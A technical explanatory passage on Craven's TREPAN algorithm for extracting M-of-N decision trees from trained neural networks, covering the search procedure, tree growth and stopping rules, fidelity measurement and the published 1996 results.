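The last step sometimes gives more than one test. One of their rules requires 5.1 times the number of true literals among B, C, D and E, plus 3.5 times the number among X, Y and Z, to exceed 10. It becomes three rules, which require at least two true literals from the first group, at least one from the first and two from the second, or all three from the second.

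MofN did well on DNA promoters, short sequences where a protein binds to start the expression of a gene. SUBSET extracted 322 rules with 1,582 conditions, which agreed with the network on 87% of the training examples. MofN's rules agreed on 99%, and before the final rewriting they numbered fewer than the 14 the experts had started with. This is partly because promoters tend to share certain bases at certain positions, but no base appears in every promoter. In one of the two binding regions, three bases each have a probability of about 0.85. If they varied independently, only 61% of promoters would have all three, but 94% would have at least two.

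MofN needs weights that fall into clusters. Knowledge-based networks usually have them because they start with them: the weights that come from the experts' rules begin near 4 or −4, and the rest near 0. Ordinary networks have no such starting point. Craven's MofN-SWS, developed before TREPAN, therefore changes the training. It uses soft weight-sharing, a technique by Nowlan and Hinton that adds a penalty for weights that do not cluster. Training minimises

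$$C = \lambda E - \sum_i \log \sum_j \pi_j\, p_j(w_i),$$

where $E$ is the error on the training examples, $w_i$ is a weight, $p_j$ is the density of the $j$th of several bell curves, and $\pi_j$ is that curve's share of the mixture. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the error counts relative to the penalty. Each curve pulls nearby weights towards its centre, and the curves themselves move during training. Craven gave every unit five curves of its own.

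He then applied MofN-SWS and TREPAN to the same networks, which he had trained with soft weight-sharing:

| Data set | Method | Accuracy | Fidelity | Literals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NETtalk | MofN-SWS | 83.0% | 91.5% | 662 |
| NETtalk | TREPAN | 84.8% | 92.1% | 72 |
| Promoters | MofN-SWS | 88.9% | 89.3% | 120 |
| Promoters | TREPAN | 89.1% | 91.7% | 120 |

(The thesis also gives the first count as 616, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint.) Only the difference in fidelity on promoters is statistically significant. But on NETtalk, TREPAN's trees were about a ninth as long, and TREPAN does not need the special training. Without soft weight-sharing, the rules for promoters were essentially the same, and those for NETtalk were equally accurate but had about 108 more literals.

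### The search

Trying every possible M-of-N test is out of the question. With 20 true-or-false features there are already 184,756 ways to choose ten of them, before deciding which to negate and what M should be. The version of TREPAN in Craven's thesis searches like this:

1. List the candidate literals. A discrete feature gives one for each value. A continuous feature gives thresholds halfway between neighbouring values in the sample, but only where the class changes, because the threshold with the highest information gain always lies at such a point.
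2. Take the literal with the highest gain as the seed.
3. Try adding each candidate literal to the current test in two ways: keep M the same, or raise it by one.
4. Reject the change if a chi-square test finds no significant difference between the new split and the old one.
5. Keep the two best tests found so far, which make up the "beam", and extend both. Stop when no change gets into the beam, and take the better of the two.
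6. Go through the literals of the chosen test in the order they were added. Remove any that can go without lowering the gain, either keeping M or lowering it by one.

Adding a literal while keeping M the same makes the test easier to pass, because one more literal can count toward M. If M also rises by one, the test becomes harder to pass than the original, because any input with M + 1 true literals in the longer list has at least M in the shorter one.

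Suppose the network outputs "yes" when at least two of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are true, and the eight possible inputs are equally common in the sample. The network outputs "yes" for four of them, so the entropy before the split is 1 bit.

| Test | Inputs that pass | "Yes" inputs among them | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 4 | 3 | 0.189 |
| 1-of-{$x_1$, $x_2$} | 6 | 4 | 0.311 |
| 2-of-{$x_1$, $x_2$} | 2 | 2 | 0.311 |
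| 1-of-{$x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$} | 7 | 4 | 0.138 |
| 2-of-{$x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$} | 4 | 4 | 1.000 |

All three features have the same gain, so let the seed be $x_1$. Adding $x_2$ and keeping M at 1 gives a test that six inputs pass. Four of those six are "yes" inputs, so their entropy is 0.918 bits. The two inputs that fail are both "no", so their entropy is 0. The gain is 1 − 6/8 × 0.918 = 0.311 bits. Adding $x_2$ and raising M to 2 gives the same gain, because the two inputs that pass are both "yes" and two of the six that fail are "yes".

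The search can reach the target, 2-of-{$x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$}, from either test. It adds $x_3$ and raises M if it starts from 1-of-{$x_1$, $x_2$}, or adds $x_3$ and keeps M if it starts from 2-of-{$x_1$, $x_2$}. The target separates the classes perfectly, so one internal node replaces five.

The search can also undo some of its choices. If it adds "not $x_3$" to a test that already contains $x_3$, exactly one of the two literals is always true. TREPAN removes both and lowers M by one, so 2-of-{$x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$, not $x_3$} becomes 1-of-{$x_1$, $x_2$}. It never adds a literal that another one implies, such as "$x_3$ above 0.5" alongside "$x_3$ above 0.8", because a single high value would then count twice.

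The pruning in step 6 removes literals that have become useless. TREPAN can drop a literal that is false for every example at the node and keep M the same, or drop one that is true for every example and lower M by one.

### Is a beam of two necessary?

ID2-of-3 uses hill climbing, which keeps only the best test at each step. Craven argues that this can go wrong at the start, because the literals $x_1$ and "not $x_1$" have the same gain and hill climbing has to pick one arbitrarily. If it picks $x_1$, he writes, it will miss the target 2-of-{not $x_1$, not $x_2$, not $x_3$}.

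The example doesn't work, because at least two of three features are false exactly when fewer than two are true. The test 2-of-{$x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$} therefore makes the same split with the branches swapped, and the search reaches it from $x_1$ as shown above. The same holds for any M-of-N test, because its "no" branch is equivalent to a test that counts the negated literals. With true-or-false features, every test the search can reach from $x_1$ therefore has an equivalent with the same gain that it can reach from "not $x_1$".

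A beam can still help because the second-best test at one step sometimes leads to the best test later. Craven tested the beam in ID2-of-3+, which improves on his ID2-of-3 by adding the beam, the chi-square check, literal pruning, C4.5's tree pruning, and literals on continuous features. He removed the first four additions one at a time and measured accuracy and size on the six data sets from the sampling experiments. Replacing the beam with hill climbing gave slightly less accurate trees on five data sets, but none of those differences was statistically significant. On the sixth, telephone faults, hill climbing was significantly more accurate, at 62.4% against 60.4%. Its trees also used fewer literals on all six.

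| Data set | Literals in ID2-of-3+ tree | Without chi-square check | Without literal pruning | With hill climbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 344 | +149 | −6 | −61 |
| Heart disease | 37 | +19 | +1 | −3 |
| NETtalk | 258 | +372 | +198 | −38 |
| DNA promoters | 41 | +1 | −1 | −8 |
| Telephone faults | 476 | +262 | +12 | −128 |
| Congressional votes | 15 | +32 | 0 | −1 |

The evidence is strongest for the chi-square check. Without it, trees had more literals on every data set and were significantly less accurate on NETtalk and congressional votes. Literal pruning made a real difference only on NETtalk. Without tree pruning, all six trees were larger and two were significantly less accurate, but TREPAN does not use that pruning method. These results apply only partly to TREPAN, because ID2-of-3+ learns from the training data alone and often has few examples at a node, while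 TREPAN has thousands.

### Larger samples and longer tests

The chi-square check is easier to pass with a larger sample. Suppose half of the examples pass the current test, and the check treats this as the expected share. At the 5% significance level Craven used, a new literal has to change the share that passes by about 10 percentage points with 100 examples, 3 points with 1,000, and 1 point with 10,000. So with 10,000 examples, a literal that moves only about 100 of them to the other branch can be accepted if it raises the gain at all.

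The published trees are consistent with this. Craven and Shavlik's conference paper used a simpler search, hill climbing with the gain ratio, which divides the gain by the entropy of the branch sizes to correct a bias towards tests with many outcomes. Craven's thesis drops the gain ratio because all of TREPAN's tests have two outcomes. The thesis also introduces the beam and raises the minimum sample tenfold. For promoters, the average tree grew from 24 literals in about nine nodes to 106 in about twelve, or from 2.6 literals per test to 9, and fidelity rose from 85.7% to 89.1%. For protein-coding DNA, the number of literals roughly doubled, from 36 to 71, and fidelity rose from 92.4% to 94.1%.

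Several settings changed at once, and the thesis also allowed larger trees, so it is unclear which change made the tests longer. A user who finds the tests too long can try a stricter significance level or a beam of one before giving up on M-of-N splits. The number of literals matters as much to a reader as the number of nodes, but the user's size limit applies only to nodes.

### TREPAN without M-of-N tests

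Craven ran TREPAN with and without M-of-N tests, using the same set-up as in the sampling experiments. With the same number of nodes, the M-of-N trees had higher fidelity on most of the six data sets. The difference was greatest for promoters, where a tree with a single M-of-N test was more faithful than much larger trees with single-feature tests. He saw the same effect in protein-coding DNA and NETtalk. According to Craven, the promoter networks give significant weight to many of the 57 positions in the sequence, so a count over many positions can predict a network's answer much better than any single position can.

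This comparison favours M-of-N, because one node can hold a dozen literals. Craven points this out, but he did not plot fidelity against the number of literals, which would have been a fairer test. The experiment shows that M-of-N trees need fewer nodes, but not whether there is less to read in them.

### What the search costs

Let $m$ be the number of examples in the node's sample, $n$ the number of features, $v$ the largest number of values that any discrete feature has (or 2 if all the features are continuous), and $d$ the node's depth in the tree. Craven's worst-case estimate for expanding one node has three factors:

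- A test can contain up to about $nv$ literals, so checking it on the whole sample takes time proportional to $mnv$.
- Each round of the search considers up to about $mn$ changes, because a continuous feature can have nearly as many thresholds as there are examples.
- There can be up to about $nv$ rounds, since each one adds a literal.

Multiplying these gives $O(m^2n^3v^2)$. Without M-of-N tests, the search is short and drawing the sample takes most of the time, so the running time falls to $O(dm^2n)$. The ratio between the two is $n^2v^2/d$, or about 10,000 at depth five for the promoter data, which has 57 features of four values each.

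Actual runs should come nowhere near that ratio. The bound assumes that the search continues until the test contains almost every possible literal. The promoter data has 228 possible literals, but the tests in the thesis averaged nine. The bound also assumes continuous features with thousands of thresholds, and the promoter data has no continuous features. The bound is more useful for showing how the time scales, since doubling the number of features can multiply it by eight.

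### Can people read these tests?

In *Concept Tree*, Renard, Woloszko and colleagues (2019) object that M-of-N tests are hard to read. A person has to keep every combination in mind at once, and a 3-of-5 test has ten of them. The "no" branch can be harder still. Failing an "and" test means that at least one condition is false, and failing an "or" test means that all of them are. If a patient fails a 3-of-5 test, at least three of the five conditions are false, but the result doesn't show which.

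Counting removes some of this difficulty. A reader can check whether three of five conditions hold for a particular patient without listing the ten combinations, and the "no" branch means "two or fewer". The objection is stronger when the reader wants to know what the network does in general. Two patients can pass the same 3-of-5 test with only one true condition in common, so the branch may not correspond to any one kind of patient. Unrelated or negated literals make this worse. Renard and colleagues keep M-of-N splits but draw each split's literals from a single group of related features. Other successors to TREPAN drop M-of-N splits.

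The usual reply is that single-feature splits would make the tree much larger at the same fidelity. Renard and colleagues accept this, citing Craven and Shavlik. Towell and Shavlik describe a similar trade-off for rules. SUBSET's individual rules were often easier to understand than MofN's, but SUBSET produced so many that the whole set was harder to understand.

If the network really does count conditions, the reply is right, because a 5-of-10 split fits on one line while an equivalent tree of single-feature splits needs 461 nodes. The evidence for real networks is weaker. The conference paper compares TREPAN's trees with C4.5 trees that were learned from the data and did not have to match the network, and the result depends on the data set. TREPAN's protein-coding trees had 36 literals against C4.5's 155, but its promoter trees had 24 against 11.

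Renard and colleagues' own experiment does not support the reply. They used TREPAN to imitate a random forest that used 134 economic indicators to predict whether US unemployment would rise, and they limited the trees to ten nodes. Average fidelity was 74% with one literal per split, 72% with up to three, and 71% with up to five. Fidelity varied by four to seven points between test sets, so these differences mean little, but allowing more literals did not raise the average.

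M-of-N splits help a lot when many features each contribute a little to the model's output, as in the promoter networks, but may not help at all when a few thresholds mostly determine it. TREPAN can run with or without these splits, so a user can extract both trees and compare their fidelity at the same number of literals.

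## Growing the tree and deciding when to stop

C4.5 and CART can expand their leaves in any order without changing the final tree, because they work from a fixed set of examples and decide whether to split each leaf based on that leaf alone. TREPAN also limits the size of the whole tree, so a split in one place may leave no room for a split elsewhere. It therefore grows the tree best-first, always expanding the leaf where a split could add most to fidelity.

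### Which leaf to expand

TREPAN gives each waiting leaf $N$ a priority:

$$f(N) = \text{reach}(N) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(N)) .$$

Here reach(N) is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity(N) is the share of those inputs on which the leaf's class matches the network's. TREPAN records what fraction of inputs takes each branch and multiplies the fractions along the path to get the reach. Suppose that three leaves are waiting:

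| Leaf | Reach | Fidelity | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.060 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.045 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.040 |

TREPAN expands leaf A, although A is the most faithful of the three leaves, because a perfect subtree there would raise the tree's fidelity by 6 percentage points. Leaf C disagrees with the network on about 40% of its inputs, but so few inputs reach it that a perfect subtree would add only 4 points. The three priorities add up to 0.145, so the whole tree disagrees with the network on 14.5% of inputs.

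The priority measures the total possible gain at a leaf, which can differ from the gain of its next split. If the best split at A recovers one point and the best split at B recovers three, TREPAN still expands A. Bastani and colleagues avoid this by finding the best split at every leaf, then expanding the leaf whose split gives the largest reduction in Gini impurity (CART's counterpart to entropy), weighted by reach. This requires a split search at every leaf, including those the tree never expands, and each search takes a lot of computation with M-of-N tests.

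The order in which nodes are expanded may not matter much in practice. Craven ran a lesion experiment that replaced best-first growth with growth one level at a time, which gives trees of 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 internal nodes. The two fidelity curves stayed close together on all six data sets, so being able to put more splits on one side of the tree gave no clear advantage. Best-first growth does give finer control over tree size, because the user can stop after any split.

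In *Top-down induction of decision trees*, Blanc, Lange and Tan (2019) studied a greedy rule of this kind. It scores each leaf by multiplying its reach by the influence of its most influential feature, meaning the chance that flipping that feature changes the answer. They assumed true-or-false features, single-feature splits and equally likely inputs. If some tree with $s$ leaves computes the function exactly, their rule needs at most $s^{O(\log(s/\varepsilon)\log(1/\varepsilon))}$ leaves to match the function on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. They also constructed functions for which the greedy tree has to be much larger than the best one.

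*Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (Moakhar, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) extended the guarantee to any distribution with independent features, such as TREPAN's instance model. The bound is still far too loose for choosing a tree size. If a full tree with 16 leaves computes the function exactly and 5% disagreement is allowed, the bound is about 6 × 10²⁷ leaves.

### When a leaf is finished

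TREPAN stops considering a leaf when it is nearly certain that the network gives one class to everything that arrives there. Let $p$ be the true share of those inputs that get the most common class, and $\hat p$ the share in a sample of $n$. Craven starts from a standard lower confidence limit for a proportion:

$$p \ge \frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} - z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} .$$

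The number $z$ depends on the confidence wanted and is 1.645 for 95%. TREPAN applies the formula only when every input in the sample has the same class, so $\hat p = 1$. The square root is then $z/2n$, the two terms in $z^2/2n$ cancel, and the limit reduces to

$$p \ge \frac{1}{1 + z^2/n} = \frac{n}{n + z^2} .$$

Setting this limit equal to $1 - \varepsilon$ and solving for $n$ gives the number of inputs required:

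$$n = \frac{z^2(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon} .$$

Craven and Shavlik set both $\varepsilon$ and the permitted chance of error to 0.05. The required number of inputs is then 2.706 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 51.4, so 52 inputs in a row with the same class are enough to stop splitting a leaf. If any of them gets a different class, the leaf stays in the queue.

The formula is an approximation. If exactly 95% of the inputs at a leaf get the same class, the probability that 52 in a row all get that class is 0.95⁵², or 6.9%, slightly above the intended 5%. Bringing it below 5% takes 59 inputs.

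The rule makes it likely that no more than about 5% of the inputs at a leaf get a different class, but the leaf may not be pure. If the network gives 2% of them another class, 52 sampled inputs will still all get the same class about 35% of the time. This matters when the rare class is the important one, because a leaf marked "okay" can contain a small group that the network classifies as sick. The 5% estimate also covers only inputs drawn from the instance model, so it may not hold for real patients if that model is poor.

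In the thesis, the rule is much stricter than the formula suggests. Every new node is topped up to 10,000 inputs before the test is applied, so a leaf is finished only if the network gives all 10,000 the same class. At the thesis's confidence level of 99%, this means that more than 99.9% of all inputs reaching the leaf would get that class. If even one of the 10,000 gets a different class, the leaf stays in the queue with a very low priority. Craven intended the test to be conservative and relied on other limits to control the size of the tree.

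A stopping rule can also tolerate some disagreements. TREPAC, the algorithm in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, divides the total number of disagreements the user will accept on the training sample equally among the leaves. If the user accepts ten disagreements and allows three internal nodes, the tree has at most four leaves, so TREPAC does not split a node with two or fewer disagreements. It also stops growing the tree once the total number of disagreements is within the user's limit.

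### The size limit and the choice among nested trees

Craven and Shavlik set the size limit at 15 internal nodes in their conference paper, and Craven set it at 31 in his thesis. These are the sizes of full binary trees with four and five levels of tests. TREPAN stops growing the tree when it reaches the limit, even if the predictions at some leaves still differ from the network's on many inputs.

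Each expansion adds one internal node, so a run produces a sequence of nested trees. In the thesis, TREPAN sets aside 10% of the training data as a validation set and returns the tree with the highest fidelity on that set. This tree can be far smaller than the size limit. With a limit of 31 internal nodes, the tree for the exchange-rate network had five and the tree for the elevator controller had four.

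C4.5 and CART grow a tree too large and then prune it, because a split that achieves nothing by itself can make the next one useful. Suppose the network outputs "yes" when exactly one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is true. Either feature alone has an information gain of zero, so a learner that stops when the gain is zero would stop before making its first split. Craven found no sign of this problem in TREPAN and suggests that M-of-N tests are less prone to it. The example supports this, since the test 1-of-{$x_1$, $x_2$} has a gain of 0.311 bits. But the search has to start from one of those two features, and when every feature has a gain near zero, chance determines which one it starts from. The validation step also helps, because TREPAN keeps growing the tree past an unproductive split and selects the best tree afterwards.

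The validation set can be too small to choose a tree reliably. With 303 heart patients and ten-fold cross-validation, about 273 patients are available for extraction, and 10% of those, about 27, are used for validation. One patient then changes the measured fidelity by 3.7 percentage points, so the size of the chosen tree depends partly on luck. It would be reasonable to look at the whole sequence of trees and take a smaller one if its fidelity is nearly as high. The network could also label thousands of artificial inputs for validation, but those inputs would reflect any faults in the instance model.

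Finally, TREPAN replaces each subtree whose leaves all predict the same class with a single leaf. Such subtrees arise because a split can have positive information gain even if the most common class is the same on both sides. Suppose the network outputs "yes" for 75% of the inputs at a node, and a split divides them into two equal halves with 90% and 60% "yes". The gain is 0.091 bits, but both children predict "yes". If no later split changes the predicted class, the test makes the tree longer without affecting its predictions. TREPAN works from the bottom of the tree upwards, so one replacement can make another possible higher up.

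### An extracted tree for heart disease

Craven's thesis includes a tree from one of the heart disease networks. It has seven internal nodes and 16 literals, somewhat fewer than the average for that data set. The root asks whether at least four of these ten literals are true:

- the patient has typical angina
- the patient has chest pain that is not angina
- the ST segment, a part of the electrocardiogram, slopes down at peak exercise
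- the ST segment slopes up at peak exercise
- exercise does not cause angina
- the patient is female
- fasting blood sugar is above 120 mg/dl
- the resting electrocardiogram is normal
- no major blood vessels show up coloured under fluoroscopy, a form of X-ray imaging
- the exercise test result is normal, with no fixed or reversible defect

A patient with four or more gets the answer "okay". (No patient can have more than eight, because each has only one type of chest pain and one slope.) Everyone else goes through a chain of single-feature tests and leaves it at the first one that gives an answer:

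1. Is the exercise test result normal? If not, "disease".
2. Are there no coloured vessels? If there are any, "disease".
3. Does the resting electrocardiogram show hypertrophy? If not, "okay".
4. Does the ST segment slope up? If so, "okay".
5. Does exercise cause angina? If not, "okay".
6. Is the chest pain type "asymptomatic"? If so, "disease"; otherwise, "okay".

For example, a man might have exercise-induced angina, a flat ST segment, asymptomatic chest pain and normal blood sugar. His resting electrocardiogram and exercise test are normal, and he has no coloured vessels. He fails the root test because only three of its ten literals are true. He then passes tests 1 and 2, and gets "okay" at test 3 because he has no hypertrophy. With one coloured vessel, he would get "disease" at test 2. A woman with his original results would get "okay" at the root.

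The last four tests only pick out one group as "disease", namely patients with hypertrophy, no upward slope, exercise-induced angina and asymptomatic chest pain. If we ignore that group, we can replace tests 3 to 6 with "okay", which leaves three internal nodes. The tree then classifies a patient as okay if at least four of the ten literals are true, or if the exercise test is normal and there are no coloured vessels.

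Surprisingly, the literals for high blood sugar and typical angina both count towards "okay". These literals probably reflect how the network uses the features, rather than a correlation with something else, because nearly all of the 10,000 inputs at the root are query instances, in which each feature varies independently of the others. A doctor might well suspect that the network has learned a quirk of a few hundred patients.

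The tree uses all eight discrete features in the data and none of the five continuous ones, which include age and cholesterol. The network may still use the continuous features, because a short tree leaves out weaker effects.

The printed tree also doesn't show how reliable each path is. *ReasonX* (2026), a method for reasoning about the explanations that decision trees give, measures this by the fidelity at each leaf, which is the estimated probability that the original model gives the leaf's class. TREPAN already calculates this number to set its priorities. Printing it and the reach beside each leaf would show the reader which paths are common and which are doubtful.

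### Signs that the size or form is wrong

A tree is probably too small if validation fidelity is still rising when growth reaches the limit. In the thesis, the trees for NETtalk averaged 26 of a possible 31 internal nodes, compared with 9 to 12 for the other five data sets. NETtalk was also the only data set on which trees learned directly from the data by ID2-of-3+ were more accurate than TREPAN's, and Craven attributes most of that gap to the size limit. The priorities of the remaining leaves show where the tree still fails to match the network.

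If a tree is too large, its last few splits add literals but don't raise fidelity on held-out examples, and may even lower it. A growing gap between fidelity on the inputs used to build the tree and on held-out ones is a sign of overfitting. Bastani and colleagues found that drawing new inputs at each node greatly reduced overfitting in their larger trees. Splits can be wasted even without overfitting, as the end of the heart disease tree shows.

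When fidelity levels off early at a disappointing value, a larger tree is unlikely to help. The tree for the exchange-rate network reached nearly 80% fidelity with its first node, and 30 more nodes did not raise this significantly. A poor instance model can cause the same plateau, so it helps to rule that out first by extracting a tree from the training data alone.

The next check is how confident the network is where the tree disagrees with it. The exchange-rate network predicted a size of change, which Craven had reduced to "up" or "down", and many of its predictions were close to zero. Trading on the tree's predictions gave a profit curve very similar to the network's, which suggests that most disagreements were over small changes. For the elevator controller, Craven plotted the network's estimated value for stopping against its value for continuing, and the two were almost equal in most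 disagreements. He suggests adding a third class, "either", for such cases.

If the network is confident where the tree is wrong, the shape of the network's decision boundary may be the problem. Suppose two features are uniform between 0 and 1, and the network outputs "yes" when $x_1$ is greater than $x_2$. Single-feature splits can only approximate this diagonal boundary with a staircase. The best staircase with nine internal nodes has a fidelity of 95%, and reaching 99% takes 49. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with surrogates that imitate a network near one input. The fidelity of ordinary trees levelled off or fell once the network had more than two or three layers. Trees with soft splits, which send an input partly down both branches, stayed more faithful.

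Greedy growth may also have missed a good small tree. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* notes that exact solvers for decision trees can use a model's outputs as labels to find the most faithful tree of a given size on a sample. This is practical only for small problems. Moakhar and colleagues cite a proof that even finding a tree within a constant factor of the smallest size is NP-hard, with or without queries. When a solver can finish, its result shows whether greedy growth missed a much better tree. If the best possible seven-node tree is hardly more faithful than TREPAN's, the user needs a larger tree or a different kind of split.

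## Measuring how closely the tree follows the network

The choices in the last section, such as when to stop growing the tree and which of the nested trees to keep, depend on estimates of fidelity. TREPAN makes those estimates from its query instances and a small validation set, both of which have already influenced the tree. A fair measurement needs inputs that were not used to build or choose the tree.

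### The procedure

Craven measures fidelity much as researchers usually measure accuracy:

1. Before training the network, set aside some real examples as a test set.
2. Train the network on the remaining examples and extract the tree. For any choice between trees or settings, use a validation set taken from these same examples.
3. Classify every test example with both the network and the tree, and calculate the fidelity.
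4. Compare each model's classes with the true ones to get the two accuracies.
5. Count the tree's internal nodes and literals.

Tree size stands in for readability, which only studies with users can measure directly.

When data is scarce, cross-validation lets every example serve as a test example once. In the ten-fold version, researchers split the data into ten parts and hold out each in turn. Each time, they train a new network on the other nine parts and extract a new tree from it. They report the average fidelity over the ten rounds.

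Step 3 does not need the true classes, so a hospital could measure a tree's fidelity on last month's patients before anyone knows which of them have heart disease.

### When one class dominates

Suppose the network answers "no" for 90% of inputs, the tree also answers "no" for 90%, and they agree on 92%. That sounds high, but a tree with a single leaf that always answers "no" would agree with the network on 90%. The counts for 1,000 inputs show the problem:

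| | Tree: yes | Tree: no |
|---|---|---|
| Network: yes | 60 | 40 |
| Network: no | 40 | 860 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from two unrelated models that give each class equally often as these two do, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} .$$

Here $p_e$ = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.56. The tree achieves only 56% of the possible improvement over chance agreement. The single-leaf tree has 90% fidelity but a kappa of 0.

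*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes calculating fidelity separately for each class as an option for unbalanced data. In the example, the tree matches the network on 96% of the inputs that the network labels "no" but on only 60% of those it labels "yes". If "yes" means heart disease, a doctor needs the second figure.

For the same match rate within each class, kappa falls as one class becomes rarer. A tree that matches the network on 95% of the inputs in each class has a kappa of 0.90 if the network gives the two classes equally often, but 0.76 if it gives one of them only 10% of the time. With two classes, it is easiest to report the counts for all four combinations of tree and network predictions, since a reader can calculate the other measures from them.

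### What 303 patients can establish

Fidelity measured on a test set has a standard error of $\sqrt{F(1-F)/n}$, where $F$ is the fidelity and $n$ is the number of examples. Craven's trees for heart disease had a fidelity of 96.0% over 303 patients, or about 12 disagreements, so the standard error is 1.1 percentage points. The two-sided version of the confidence limit in TREPAN's stopping rule gives a 95% interval of about 93% to 98%.

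That interval describes the average over ten trees. Each tree was tested on only about 30 patients, and if it agrees with its network on 29 of 30, its own interval runs from 83% to 99%. The published figure is decent evidence about TREPAN's performance on this kind of data, but much weaker evidence about any particular tree. The easiest way to get a more precise estimate for one tree is to test it on new records, which don't need known classes. With 1,000 records, the standard error at 96% agreement would be 0.6 percentage points.

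### The results from 1996

Craven chose six data sets on which networks were more accurate than ordinary tree learners. He trained networks with at most one layer of hidden units for five of them, and used ensembles of twenty networks each for the sixth, on telephone faults. He ran ten-fold cross-validation on every data set except protein-coding DNA, where he used four folds so that similar genes stayed together.

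| Data set | Examples | Features | Classes | Average network parameters | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 20,000 | 64 | 2 | 2,641 | 94.1% |
| Heart disease | 303 | 13 | 2 | 267 | 96.0% |
| NETtalk | 5,438 | 7 | 5 | 2,342 | 91.0% |
| DNA promoters | 468 | 57 | 2 | 2,277 | 89.1% |
| Telephone faults | 2,686 | 23 | 3 | 10,839 | 89.3% |
| Congressional votes | 435 | 15 | 2 | 673 | 96.8% |

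(The thesis's own summary gives 97.7% for congressional votes, but its results table has 96.8%.)

Fidelity does not fall steadily as the networks get bigger. The trees extracted from the promoter networks have the lowest fidelity of the six, even though those networks have about as many parameters as the NETtalk networks and fewer than the protein-coding networks.

| Data set | Network accuracy | TREPAN | C4.5 | ID2-of-3+ |
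|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 93.1% | 90.4% | 91.9% |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 83.2% | 74.6% | 76.2% |
| NETtalk | 87.2% | 83.9% | 80.9% | 85.3% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.4% | 85.0% | 82.7% |
| Telephone faults | 65.3% | 63.3% | 60.7% | 60.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 91.3% | 89.7% | 90.8% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than both kinds of directly learned tree on every data set except NETtalk. The advantage over both was statistically significant for protein-coding DNA, heart disease and telephone faults. On NETtalk, ID2-of-3+ was significantly more accurate than TREPAN. Craven used a paired t-test to check whether the average difference between two methods across the folds could be due to chance. He notes that this test may somewhat overstate significance because the folds share training data.

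Craven reports fidelity only for TREPAN's trees, so it is unclear how much of that fidelity comes from imitating the network. A tree learned from the true classes, such as C4.5's, will also agree with an accurate network most of the time, and the published accuracies limit how often. For heart disease, the networks and the C4.5 trees differ in accuracy by 9.9 points, so they must disagree on at least 9.9% of patients. C4.5's fidelity is therefore at most 90.1%, well below TREPAN's 96.0%. For protein-coding DNA, C4.5's fidelity could be anywhere between 84.5% and 96.3%, a range that includes TREPAN's 94.1%. Heart disease is the only problem for which the published figures show that TREPAN's trees follow the network more closely than C4.5's. Anyone repeating the experiment should also measure the fidelity of a directly learned tree, which takes almost no extra work.

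The sizes are harder to summarise. Each cell gives the average number of internal nodes, then of literals:

| Data set | TREPAN | C4.5 | ID2-of-3+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 9 / 71 | 153 / 153 | 63 / 344 |
| Heart disease | 11 / 24 | 16 / 16 | 13 / 37 |
| NETtalk | 26 / 69 | 88 / 88 | 137 / 258 |
| DNA promoters | 12 / 106 | 7 / 7 | 13 / 41 |
| Telephone faults | 10 / 26 | 35 / 35 | 215 / 476 |
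| Congressional votes | 12 / 30 | 11 / 11 | 7 / 15 |

(One table in the thesis gives 110 literals for ID2-of-3+ on telephone faults. That cannot be right, since 215 internal nodes need at least 215 literals. Another table has 476.)

Craven concludes that the extracted trees are generally as comprehensible as the directly learned ones. TREPAN's trees have fewer literals than C4.5's on three data sets and more on the other three. On the promoters data set, they have 15 times as many literals and are 2.4 percentage points more accurate, but the difference in accuracy is not statistically significant.

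Fidelity is higher in the thesis than in Craven and Shavlik's smaller experiment for the conference paper on all four of that paper's data sets. Besides the increases for promoters and protein-coding DNA mentioned earlier, it rose from 94.1% to 96.0% for heart disease and from 95.9% to 96.8% for congressional votes. The networks' accuracies are identical in the two publications, so the change probably comes from the extraction.

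Small differences between the two publications deserve little weight. C4.5's accuracy on the heart data is 71.0% in the paper and 74.6% in the thesis, a bigger change than the rise in TREPAN's fidelity on the same data. TREPAN's lead over C4.5 on congressional votes was significant in the paper but not in the thesis.

### Exchange rates: 80% fidelity and nearly the same profit

Craven also extracted trees from two networks that other researchers had trained for their own purposes. Both cases partly show where the tree and the network disagree.

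Andreas Weigend and colleagues had trained a network to predict daily changes in the exchange rate between the US dollar and the German mark. Craven's tree describes only whether the prediction is up or down. Its five internal nodes are a 5-of-10 test at the root and four single-feature tests below it. The root test counts the same Swiss franc measure at two thresholds, below 0.39 and below 0.16, although TREPAN's rules forbid a literal that another one implies. The test set was the last 216 trading days in the data.

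| Method | Accuracy | Literals |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 61.6% | – |
| TREPAN | 60.6% | 14 |
| ID2-of-3+ | 59.3% | 303 |
| C4.5 | 52.8% | 103 |
| Predict the same direction as yesterday | 52.8% | – |

TREPAN's result is not explained by its shorter list of features. The network used only 20 of the 69 available features, so Craven gave the other two learners the same 20. C4.5 rose to 54.6% and ID2-of-3+ fell to 57.4%.

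The tree's fidelity was only about 80%, so it disagreed with the network on around 43 days. Because there are two classes, exactly one of the models was right on each of those days. Over the whole test set the network was right on 133 days and the tree on 131, so each must have been right on about half of the disagreements. The network was right about 64% of the time when the tree agreed with it and about 52% when it did not. Although 43 days are too few to be sure, this fits Craven's explanation that most disagreements are over small changes.

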